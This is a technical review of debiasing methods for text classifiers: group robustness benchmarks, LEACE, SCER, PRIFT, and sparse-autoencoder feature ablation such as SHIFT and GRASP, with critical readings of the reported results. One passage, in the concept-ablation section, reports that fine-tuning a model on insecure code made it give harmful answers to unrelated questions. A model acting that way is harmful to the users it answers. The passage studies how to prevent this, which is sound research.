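Each task had ten surface patterns, which a language model had proposed and statistical tests had confirmed. The MultiNLI patterns include three versions of word overlap, several kinds of negation, and a hypothesis much longer than its premise. On CivilComments, seven patterns concern religion, race, sexual orientation, or racism and sexism. The other three are insults, interjections and frequent use of "you".

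They compared these methods:

- last-layer refitting (DFR) on training examples that balance each pattern, and a variant that fine-tunes the whole model on such examples
- product of experts, with a bias-only model that sees only the patterns, and a weighted variant that also reweights the groups
- LEACE, which erases the patterns from the representation
- JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a second classifier with extra weight on the examples that ERM got wrong, and needs no signal labels
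- SCER, which penalises the classifier for relying on the signal

SCER used slightly different signal definitions from the other methods. On MultiNLI it used only negation words, and on CivilComments it used a single signal for whether a comment matched any of the ten patterns. The comparison also leaves out group DRO and plain subsampling.

### How SCER works

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds two terms to the group DRO loss. The method first computes the average representation of each group. The spurious direction is the difference between these group averages across signal values within a class, averaged over classes. The core direction is the difference between them across classes within a signal value, averaged over signal values.

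In the two-number example with a correlation of 0.8, female nurses differ on average from male nurses by (0, 2) and from female professors by (2, 0). The first difference reflects only gender and the second only profession, whereas the covariance that LEACE uses, (0.8, 1), mixes the two. But if signal and label always coincide, the first comparison is impossible because there are no male nurses.

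For a classifier with weights β, the method measures its reliance on each direction relative to the spread of its scores:

$$s = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma\, \beta}}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma\, \beta}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} + \lambda_s\, s - \lambda_c\, c$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation, 𝓛_worst is the group DRO loss, and the user chooses λₛ and λ_c. When the worst group is one of the rare combinations, Park and colleagues derive its error as Φ((s − c)/2). The least-squares fit in the two-number example has weights of about 1 and 0.33. Relative to the noise within a group, s is 1.25 and c is 3.80, so the formula gives an error of 10%. This agrees with the 89.9% accuracy on male nurses and female professors calculated earlier.

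The published definitions are odd in two ways. They take the absolute value of each coordinate of the differences, which discards its sign. They also average the alignment over the weight vectors of all classes, which in a two-class classifier tend to point in opposite directions and cancel. The released code may handle this differently.

### A different winner on each task

The table gives Ravuru and Srivastava's results, averaged over the seeds. WGA is worst-group accuracy. For MultiNLI it covers the usual six groups.

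| Method | CivilComments WGA, BERT | RoBERTa | HANS accuracy, BERT | RoBERTa | MultiNLI WGA, BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.0% | 55.7% | 52.4% | 74.5% | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| Last-layer refitting | 71.8% | 72.1% | no gain | no gain | 37.9% | 70.9% |
| Whole-model fine-tuning | 67.0% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 76.7% | 68.6% | 74.0% |
| SCER | 67.1% | 67.6% | 59.6% | 75.3% | 73.9% | 77.0% |
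| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 78.0% | 71.3% | 77.0% |
| Weighted product of experts | 64.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 78.6% | 73.2% | 77.0% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% | 57.3% | 71.6% | 35.2% | 71.3% |
| JTT | – | – | 58.2% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 70.1% |

On CivilComments, every method tested beat ERM, and last-layer refitting improved on it the most with both models. The BERT figure for refitting uses nine of the ten patterns. With all ten, the figure is 70.7%, and the difference is well within the variation between seeds.

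These gains probably overstate how much the classifiers stopped relying on identity. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic (16% of those that mention an identity and 8% of the rest), according to the group sizes that Gao and colleagues list. A classifier trained with ERM is therefore likely to label unclear comments "non-toxic", and its worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians. Any method that makes it flag more comments can raise the worst-group score, even if it relies on identity as much as before.

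Product of experts seems to have worked partly this way. BERT's average accuracy, with the 16 groups weighted equally, was 77.7% with ERM and 77.6% with product of experts, so the seven-point gain on the worst group came from spreading the errors more evenly. Ravuru and Srivastava also built a bias-only model from ten insults and no identity terms, and worst-group accuracy rose further, to 69.3%.

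The ranking is different on HANS. Half of its pairs are true entailments, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, and BERT with ERM did little better. Weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points and lowered ordinary MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Its lead over the unweighted version is small compared with the standard deviation between seeds, which is about four points. With ERM, RoBERTa already did much better than BERT, and it gained only 4.1 points.

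HANS divides its pairs by how the hypothesis overlaps with the premise. In the lexical subset, the hypothesis uses words from the premise in any order. In the subsequence subset, it is an unbroken run of words from the premise, such as "The lawyer slept" from "The judge near the lawyer slept". In the constituent subset, it is a complete phrase from the premise, such as "The judge resigned" from "Unless the judge resigned, the lawyer waited". The next table shows BERT's accuracy on the pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

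| Method | Lexical | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| SCER | 36.0% | 6.7% | 21.2% |
| Weighted product of experts | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| LEACE | 50.2% | 35.8% | 34.3% |

Even the best methods failed on most of the subsequence and constituent pairs. The lexical scores are also unstable. Unweighted product of experts scored 37%, 51% and 75% with the three seeds.

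LEACE looks competitive in this table because it made BERT answer "entailment" less often in general, and accuracy on true entailments fell to 72%. Weighted product of experts also lost some accuracy on true entailments. The paper reports that accuracy as above 97%, but the overall score and the three equal-sized subsets imply about 93%.

### What went wrong with LEACE

Applying LEACE to BERT lowered ordinary MultiNLI accuracy by about 15 points and worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 35.2%. This fits the earlier point about correlated signals, since word overlap and negation both predict the label.

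Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment on IMDB film reviews is a clearer case, in which the statistical tests had selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent" that are evidence of the sentiment itself. In a single run, erasing eight such patterns with LEACE cut accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The accuracy of the other methods they tried stayed within half a percentage point of ERM's.

However, the damage on MultiNLI depended heavily on the model. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was the same with LEACE as with ERM. On SNLI, a similar dataset that neither model had trained on, LEACE lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 2.0 points and BERT's by 17.5. The paper also describes the edit as an orthogonal projection, which LEACE generally isn't, so the implementation may differ from the original. I would not treat a 15-point drop as typical of LEACE.

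### Why refitting helped on only one task

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the reversal likely comes from the structure of the shortcuts. Identity terms on CivilComments mostly point towards one class, "toxic", and the encoder already separates the classes well, so new weights in the last layer are enough. On MultiNLI, different syntactic patterns point towards each of the three labels, and they think a new last layer on a frozen encoder is too inflexible to correct this. They did not measure how identity or word overlap is distributed through the representation, so whether overlap is more widely spread than identity remains untested.

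Freezing the encoder mattered on MultiNLI, at least for BERT. Fine-tuning the whole model gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%, against 37.9% for refitting only the last layer. On CivilComments, fine-tuning the whole model did worse than refitting the last layer for BERT and about the same for RoBERTa.

But the number of classes doesn't explain the collapse, because RoBERTa had the same three labels and refitting left its worst-group accuracy almost unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted BERT's last layer on MultiNLI and reached 74.7%, well above the usual ERM scores. They used examples the encoder hadn't trained on, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava drew their balanced groups from the training data, which usually works less well.

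The fitting procedure also affects accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava fitted the last layer with Kirichenko and colleagues' penalty, BERT's ordinary MultiNLI accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% across three seeds, while RoBERTa's stayed near 87.4%. They used a different penalty for their main results, but BERT's last layer seems easy to damage.

They also repeated their editing test on BERT after debiasing. Refitting the last layer reduced the effect of the edits on its predictions by 62%, as did fine-tuning the whole model. Product of experts reduced it by 52%, with large variation between seeds. The paper doesn't specify the task. If it was MultiNLI, the result counts against the claim that the last layer is too inflexible. But a less confident classifier would also show smaller effects, even if it relied on the patterns just as much.

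### PRIFT and its 20-point gain

PRIFT, which Gao and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, combines a projection with group DRO. It works as follows:

1. Write a prompt for each value of the signal, such as "A text written in the style of Hemingway". Encode it with E5, the same pretrained encoder that represents the texts, to get a direction v of length 1.
2. Assign each text to the signal value whose prompt is most similar to it, or use the true value if there are labels.
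3. Measure the text's component along that direction, α = hᵀv, where h is its representation. Then move this component towards ᾱ, the average for training texts with the same signal value:

$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda(\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\,v$$

4. Train a linear classifier on the edited vectors to predict the label and the signal together, with group DRO weights.

With λ = 1, the edit gives every text assigned to Hemingway the same component along the Hemingway direction. The groups' averages still differ, so unlike LEACE, the edit doesn't hide the signal. Gao and colleagues intend this because they want to preserve each group's general structure.

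The claimed gain of over 20 points on CivilComments depends on how much labelling the method gets:

| Source of the signal values | CivilComments WGA |
|---|---|
| True labels | 78.2% |
| Probe trained on all the labels | 77.7% |
| Prompts only | 74.1% |
| Probe trained on 10% of the labels | 70.4% |
| ERM, no debiasing | 57.4% |

The gain is 16.7 percentage points with prompts only, and it exceeds 20 points only when the training comments have signal labels. The version with true labels would also need the true signal for every new comment, because the edit depends on it.

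The paper is inconsistent about the prompt-only result. The main table gives 74.12%, the text gives 78.12%, and an appendix gives 88.12% for hand-written prompts, all with the same average accuracy of 91.29%. Until someone reproduces the method, 74.1% seems the safest figure because three other tables match it.

The paper's strongest competing method without signal labels is CCR, from Zhou and Zhu, with 70.7%. CCR trains BERT with a penalty that keeps the last layer's features uncorrelated, and treats the training examples that BERT misclassifies as the rare groups. It then refits the last layer with more weight on those groups and an extra term that favours features whose removal would change a correct answer. PRIFT's lead of 3.5 points may partly reflect its different encoder. The ablation can't show whether it does, because it lists the same ERM scores for CivilComments and MultiNLI as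 the main comparison.

In that ablation, the projection alone raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 65.8%, close to LEACE's result on BERT in Ravuru and Srivastava's study. Group DRO alone reached 63.4%. On a small dataset of beer reviews, each component alone did worse than ERM (82.1% and 70.0%, against 90.0%), but the two together reached 93.0%.

### Scores since 2019

The older scores give context for these gains. The SCER row comes from Park and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues report the others.

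| Method | Signal labels used in training | CivilComments WGA | MultiNLI WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 57.4% | 67.9% |
| Group DRO (2019) | All training examples | 69.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer refitting (2022) | A small balanced set | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| CCR (2024) | None | 70.7% | 75.2% |
| SCER (2025) | All training examples | 74.0% | 76.8% |
| PRIFT (2026) | None, but prompts name the signal | 74.1% | 79.6% |

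On CivilComments, the best scores have risen by about four points since group DRO. On MultiNLI, only PRIFT beats group DRO's 2019 result. Park and colleagues call SCER the best method on MultiNLI because they compare it with a later group DRO score of 76.0%, and SCER's lead over that score is only about as large as the variation between runs.

SCER's lead on CivilComments is also doubtful. Park and colleagues report 74.0% for SCER, with a standard deviation of one point, compared with 73.7% for LISA, which blends training examples from different groups, and 73.3% for a simple resampling baseline. Ravuru and Srivastava obtained only 67.1% for SCER with BERT, perhaps because they merged all ten patterns into a single signal.

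### What the benchmarks leave out

All of these results come from small encoders. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and the version of E5 in PRIFT is of similar size. Extrapolating from these results to current large models would be risky, because better pretraining did not have a consistent effect even among these encoders. With ERM, RoBERTa scored 22 points higher than BERT on HANS but 3 points lower on the worst group of CivilComments.

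The scores also cover only a few of the shortcuts the classifiers use. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited the patterns out of CivilComments texts, BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell by 43 to 52 points for the identity-related patterns, 67 for insults, 40 for frequent use of "you" and 24 for interjections. Each edit could remove several patterns at once, so these figures are upper bounds on each pattern's effect. Insults are legitimate evidence of toxicity under most definitions, but addressing someone as "you" isn't, and none of the 16 groups would reveal a classifier's reliance on "you".

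The tests for MultiNLI also miss a shortcut. Removing word overlap lowered BERT's predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and HANS tests for reliance on overlap. Shortening an unusually long hypothesis lowered the predicted probability of "neutral" by 11 points, but neither HANS nor the negation groups test for reliance on length.

Worst-group accuracy does not measure lost accuracy on the other groups. For BERT on CivilComments, last-layer refitting reduced average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%, which is 16 more mistakes per 1,000 comments, an increase of over a fifth. In Park and colleagues' comparison, average accuracy was 81.7% for SCER and 85.4% for ERM.

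Debiasing may also lower accuracy on other tasks. Ravuru and Srivastava used the BERT classifiers trained on MultiNLI to sort news articles by topic without further training. Accuracy was 66.8% with ERM and 61.0% with product of experts, but it varied by five to eight points between seeds, so three runs are too few to establish a loss of that size.

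## Finding and switching off individual features

Projection and reweighting both fail when every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, because the gender labels are then a copy of the profession labels. Marks and colleagues designed a method for this case. They split the language model's internal vectors into many small components, found the ones that strongly influenced the classifier's predictions, and switched off those they judged irrelevant to a person's profession. This removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender without using gender labels.

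They argue that such cases can arise in practice when the examples of each class come from different sources. For example, if all the toxic comments in a training set came from one website and all the harmless ones from another, relabelling could not separate toxicity from website.

### Splitting a representation into features

Neurons, the individual numbers in a representation, are the obvious components to inspect, but each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. Marks and colleagues show a neuron from the biography classifier that is active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly in sentences with capital letters or numbers. This pattern doesn't show whether the neuron matters for gender or for profession.

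A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of components that are easier to interpret:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{D} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, called a feature, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. The feature's activation, fᵢ(x), is never negative and is zero for most features on any given text. The vector b is a constant offset, and the error ε(x) is the part of x that the features don't reproduce. In an invented example, the vector for a nurse's biography might be 3 times a "nursing terms" feature plus 2 times a "female pronouns" feature, a few dozen smaller terms and an error.

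The network computes all the activations in one step, f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions vᵢ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad \hat{x} = x - \varepsilon(x)$$

The first term falls as the reconstruction improves. The second grows with the total activation, so training pushes the network to use few features at a time. Neither term involves labels. Marks and colleagues trained each SAE on about 2 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of general text.

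Pythia-70M has six layers, and each layer has three SAEs, trained on different places: the output of the attention step, which moves information between words; the output of the MLP step, which processes each word separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both steps add. Another SAE covers the word embeddings, for a total of 19 SAEs with 32,768 features each. The features explain 83% to 99% of the variance, depending on the place. In the layer that feeds the classifier, they explain 88%, with an average of 61 features active per token.

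Marks and colleagues recruited machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable neurons and features were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When chosen at random, neurons averaged 33 and features 53. Among those with the largest effects on the biography classifier, neurons averaged 36 and features 82.

The error stays in the computation, so inserting an SAE doesn't change the language model's output. Switching off a set S of features then changes the vector by exactly what those features contributed:

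$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Switching off a feature resembles a projection but differs in two ways. First, LEACE computes its direction from the gender labels, so the direction also picks up profession when the two are correlated. The feature directions vᵢ come from general text and don't depend on the correlation in the biographies. Second, switching off a feature has no effect on texts where it isn't active, while a linear projection changes almost every text's vector a little. However, any gender information in ε(x) stays in the vector and can't be read or switched off.

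### Estimating what each feature does to the classifier

Nobody can inspect all of the roughly 620,000 features in these dictionaries, so the next step is to find the ones that affect the classifier. Marks and colleagues measure each feature's indirect effect, which is how much some metric m of the output changes when they set the feature to zero and let the rest of the network recompute.

$$\mathrm{IE}(f_i; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

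For the biography classifier, m can be the loss, −log C(y | x), where C(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct profession. A positive effect means that the loss rises without the feature, so the classifier was using it to get the training example right. The calculation needs only the profession labels. One can also use a pair of texts and replace the feature's activation on the first text with its value on the second, instead of with zero. Doing this with "The teacher" and "The teachers", for example, shows which features make the model choose "is" or "are".

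Measuring every effect directly would take one run of the model per feature and text. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once, by assuming that the loss changes in a straight line as the activation falls to zero:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(f_i; x) = -f_i(x)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

The gradient estimate of a feature's effect on the loss can be badly wrong when the classifier is already confident. Suppose the classifier gives a female nurse's biography a score of 4 in favour of "nurse", and one gender feature supplies all of it. The loss is log(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.02. Removing the feature would lower the score to 0 and raise the loss to log 2 ≈ 0.69, a true effect of 0.67. The gradient estimate is only 0.07, because the loss is nearly flat at a score of 4.

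Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between zero and the actual activation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}}(f_i; x) = -f_i(x)\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{f_i = \frac{k}{N} f_i(x)}$$

With N = 10, the value that Marks and colleagues use, the estimate in the example is 0.77. The method takes more computation because it needs N gradients, and it has to treat features in successive parts of the network separately. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on a grammar task. The plain gradient was accurate for most features but too low for some in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did much better, so they used integrated gradients.

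### SHIFT step by step

The full method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), starts from a trained classifier, its training data, and SAEs for the underlying language model.

1. Estimate each feature's indirect effect on every training text, add up the effects over the words in the text, and average over texts. Keep the features whose average effect exceeds a threshold in either direction.
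2. Have a person look at each remaining feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones by setting them to zero whenever the language model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data, using representations from the edited model.

Marks and colleagues tested this on the classifier they had trained only on male professors and female nurses. The first step left 67 features. To interpret a feature, they looked at the passages in a large text collection that activated it most strongly and the words whose predicted probability changed most when they ablated it.

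Many of the features detected gendered pronouns or names. One was active on words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely as the next word, so the researchers ablated it. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In total they judged 55 features irrelevant and kept 12, which fits the finding that the original classifier's answers mostly followed gender.

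The method ablates features throughout the network, so removing a pronoun feature in an early layer also changes what later layers compute. Retraining changes only the linear classifier on top, and it still uses the data on male professors and female nurses.

### What SHIFT achieved

The table gives results on data with equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession. A classifier that doesn't use gender would have about 50% agreement with gender.

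| Method | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
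| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ablation alone. Judging by the figures, it raised accuracy on male nurses and female professors from about 24% to 84.5%, while lowering accuracy on female nurses and male professors from 99% to 92.5%. Retraining then raised these to about 91% and 95%. The retrained classifier's worst-group accuracy is within three points of that of a classifier trained on balanced data, and its average accuracy is the same.

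Retraining on perfectly confounded data helped because ablation had left little usable gender information in the representation, so the new classifier had to rely on signs of profession. Before ablation, using gender was the easiest way to fit these data. With LEACE on the full set of 28 occupations, refitting had brought back much of the gender gap. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but in the biographies used here, any remaining gender information would have helped the classifier fit the training data.

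Ablating random features had no effect, but this is a weak control. Most features in the dictionaries are inactive on most texts, so removing 55 random ones would rarely affect any classifier. Ablating 55 features chosen at random from the 67 would have better tested how much the human judgements contributed.

The table also has no error bars and covers one pair of professions and one shortcut. On a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT worked well only after retraining. *SAEBench (2025)* later turned the procedure into an automated score for SAEs, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models (2026)* used SHIFT as a baseline on the same biographies.

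### Listing what the classifier may use

Concept bottleneck probing reaches the same goal from the other side. SHIFT asks a person to reject irrelevant features, and concept bottleneck probing asks for a list of relevant concepts, then hides everything else from the classifier. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for images:

1. Choose 20 keywords for the task. They used ten for nurses, such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication", and ten for professors, such as "tenure", "dissertation" and "sabbatical".
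2. Run each keyword through Pythia-70M, take the vector for its last token, and subtract the average over all 20 keywords.
3. Represent each biography by 20 numbers, its cosine similarities to the keyword vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.
4. Train a logistic regression on these 20 numbers.

This needs neither an SAE nor any knowledge of the shortcut, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 67.7%, a good result for a method that requires so little. But its predictions still matched gender 60.1% of the time, probably because the language model's vectors for words like "nurse" are closer to those for women's biographies. Choosing neutral-looking keywords doesn't prevent this, and logistic regression on confounded data will give extra weight to any keyword that reveals gender.

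### Neurons, and features chosen with labels

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons in place of SAE features, but they could interpret almost none of the neurons and so had no basis for choosing which to ablate. Instead, they used the labels in the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons with the largest effects on gender prediction, and set those to their average values. Worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%. They attribute this to the neurons most involved in predicting gender also being useful for predicting profession.

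They say the comparison gave neurons an unfair advantage, since it used labels that SHIFT doesn't have. But it also put neurons at a disadvantage. In their grammar experiments, ablating a few features destroyed the model's performance, while ablating neurons took hundreds to have the same effect. Ablating 55 neurons is therefore a much smaller intervention than ablating 55 features. The experiment shows that ablating a few neurons isn't enough, but ablating more might have removed more of the bias, with some loss of profession accuracy.

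They also used the balanced labels to choose features, taking the 55 of the 67 that contributed most to predicting gender. Average accuracy was the same as when people chose the features, but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9% against 76.0%. They conclude that people had picked the best features, or nearly the best.

However, the 62.9% is probably an error. If the four groups are the same size, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender agreement of 54.3% imply that male nurses and female professors averaged about 84%, while male professors and female nurses averaged about 93%. If any group were at 62.9%, the other group in its pair would have to be above 100%. The averages alone still support the weaker conclusion that human judgement did about as well as selection with labels.

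A person reading the features could choose which to switch off better than selection with labels does. Selection with labels ranks features one at a time by their effect on gender prediction and ignores how much each contributes to recognising the profession, which a person can take into account.

### What replaces the gender labels

SHIFT still needs profession labels, and it replaces the gender labels with three other things.

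- An SAE for the language model. Training one is expensive, but it happens once per model and the result works for any task. Suites of SAEs are already public for some open models.
- Unlabelled text in which to see what activates each feature. This can be general text, and Marks and colleagues used no additional biographies for it.
- A person's judgement about what is relevant to the task. With 67 features this is a manageable job, but Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may describe the same feature differently.

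Unlike the classifier's training set, the general text used to train the SAE mentions women who aren't nurses and nurses who aren't women. This is presumably why the SAE learned separate features for gender and nursing. In that sense SHIFT does use texts in which the signal and the label occur separately, but nobody has to find or label them.

Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they had built the training set around gender and then judged the features themselves. Someone who expects a gender shortcut will more easily recognise a feature for "née" as irrelevant than someone who doesn't know what is wrong with the classifier.

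### Penalising features during training

In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) act on features while training the classifier, and use a language model to judge the features. They represent each text by a vector from the middle layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and train an SAE with 65,536 features on these vectors. The SAE reconstructs each vector using only the 20 most active features.

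Many SAE features never activate on a given task's texts. Wu and colleagues therefore train the SAE further on those texts, training the inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. For toxicity detection, this reduced the number of inactive features from 29,498 to 12,185.

They then give GPT-4o-mini the ten text snippets that activate each feature most, and ask it to summarise the pattern and rate its relevance to the task on a four-step scale, using human-written guidelines. For toxicity, it rated a feature for "I want to rob a" as relevant and one for the word "According" as irrelevant. Some of its other judgements look doubtful. For recognising helpful replies, it summarised a feature that activates on a Japanese mayonnaise, a Ugandan dish and two video games as references to diverse cultural items, and rated it as relevant.

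The paper is also inconsistent about which features count as unintended. The main text includes every feature rated below "Yes", the top rating, while the appendix includes only those rated below "Probably".

Training then uses the unintended features twice. Let x⁺ be the representation after subtracting them, U the set of unintended features and θ the classifier's weights. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(y, f_\theta(x^+)\big) + \beta \sum_{i \in U} \lvert \theta^\top v_i \rvert$$

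where 𝓛_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The classifier's score is θᵀx, and x contains the term fᵢ(x)vᵢ, so θᵀvᵢ is the amount by which the score changes when feature i becomes one unit more active. The penalty pushes these sensitivities towards zero.

Wu and colleagues argue that the penalty is still useful after the features are removed from the input, because the remaining features can carry the influence of the removed ones. Similarly, removing an applicant's gender from a job application doesn't help much if the name "Alice" is still there. They argue that the penalty also catches features that the judge missed, provided those features point in directions similar to the removed ones.

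Fairness researchers have a more direct remedy, which is to penalise the covariance between the unwanted feature and the prediction. Wu and colleagues rejected it because SAE features are active so rarely. If a feature appears in 1% of texts, estimating its average activation to within a tenth of a standard deviation takes

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\left(\frac{1.96}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 38{,}400$$

texts at 95% confidence, more than most classification datasets contain.

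They tested the method on three tasks:

- Toxicity: detect harmful requests among 2,853 real user queries. The training data were conversations from a different source.
- Reward modelling: pick the reply that people preferred in 2,985 pairs of conversations, again after training on a different source.
- Diagnosis: tell pneumonia from an upper respiratory infection, with a dataset of 529 conversations between patients and doctors.

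The table gives averages over six runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the classifier flags).

| Method | Toxicity, F1 | Reward modelling, accuracy | Diagnosis, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 40.8% | 67.3% | 61.9% |
| Early stopping | 41.0% | 69.0% | 63.2% |
| Best other regulariser | 44.8% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
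| Features subtracted, no penalty | 40.8% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| Full method, SAE not adapted to the task | 49.5% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| Full method | 50.4% | 72.4% | 68.2% |

The clearest gain is on toxicity. The reward-modelling result is only one point above the best conventional regulariser. The three-point lead on diagnosis is weak evidence of an improvement because the score had a standard deviation of six points between runs.

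Wu and colleagues' toxicity figures are inconsistent. They give the share of toxic queries as 7.33%, but with that share and the reported accuracy of 75.6%, F1 couldn't exceed 38%, and the reported F1 is higher. At least 12% of the test queries must have been toxic. This doesn't affect the ranking, since every method was tested on the same queries.

Subtracting the features without the penalty brought no consistent improvement over early stopping. This seems to count against SHIFT, though the error term may explain part of the difference. Even after adaptation, these SAEs had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.23 to 0.34, so a large part of each vector lay outside the features. Subtraction couldn't remove that part, and a newly trained classifier could still use it. The penalty applies to the classifier's weights, so it also limits how much the classifier can use the error term. SHIFT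 used more accurate SAEs and ablated features at many points in the network.

The SHIFT experiment measured whether the method removed one dominant shortcut. Wu and colleagues targeted no particular shortcut and report no group accuracies, so their gains show that the classifiers performed better on new data, but not what they stopped using.

Part of the gain could come from the penalty shrinking the weights overall. Mistral's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and if GPT-4o-mini flagged many more features than that, a classifier probably couldn't avoid all of them without setting its weights to zero. An ordinary penalty on large weights scored only 42.7% on toxicity, so shrinkage alone doesn't explain the gain. But Wu and colleagues didn't try penalising randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much the relevance judgements mattered.

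### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT and the method of Wu and colleagues both leave the language model's weights unchanged. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is for cases where the language model itself is learning from the biased data. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe it as finding a direction for the unwanted concept and ablating it from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. The edit is the same projection as in a single round of INLP, but applying it during training changes its effect. Later layers don't receive the component along the concept's direction, so they can't use it to lower the training loss. The gradient that passes back through the edit has no component along that direction either, so it doesn't train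 earlier layers to express the concept more strongly along it.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in models that write text. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain this as a shortcut. The dataset's creators generated the code with instructions to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would, so every example combined the task with a malicious persona. As with the male professors and female nurses, nothing in the data separates the two. When the instructions presented the same kind of code as educational, the harmful answers didn't appear.

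Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that concept ablation requires someone to know which concept to look for, and nobody had predicted that insecure code would have this effect. They also object that ablation removes the concept everywhere, including where the model had good reason to use it before fine-tuning.

They propose editing the gradient instead. Their method, GRASP, represents the unwanted concept in each weight matrix by a pair of directions, u for what the matrix writes and v for what it reads. At every training step, it removes the matching part of the gradient g:

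$$g' = g - \langle g,\, u v^\top \rangle\, u v^\top$$

The model keeps whatever use of the concept it already had, but fine-tuning can't add to it along those directions. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this reportedly removed all the harmful answers and left the model performing 98% as well on the coding task as one with ordinary fine-tuning.

The objection to removing a concept everywhere also applies to SHIFT. Ablating gender features does little harm when the task is to distinguish nurses from professors, because gender is irrelevant to that task. In medical diagnosis, a patient's sex can be both real evidence and a shortcut in the same dataset, and ablating every feature that represents sex would remove the evidence along with the shortcut.

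## How well feature editing holds up in later tests

SHIFT's strongest result came from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In June 2026, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* repeated the biography test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. The training set again contained only male professors and female nurses, and the test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

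| Method | 2B: profession accuracy | 2B: agreement with gender | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession accuracy | 9B: agreement with gender | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% |
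| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |
| Linear probing on SAE features | 90.5% | 51.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 50.5% | 91.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 50.2% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 50.0% | 91.5% |
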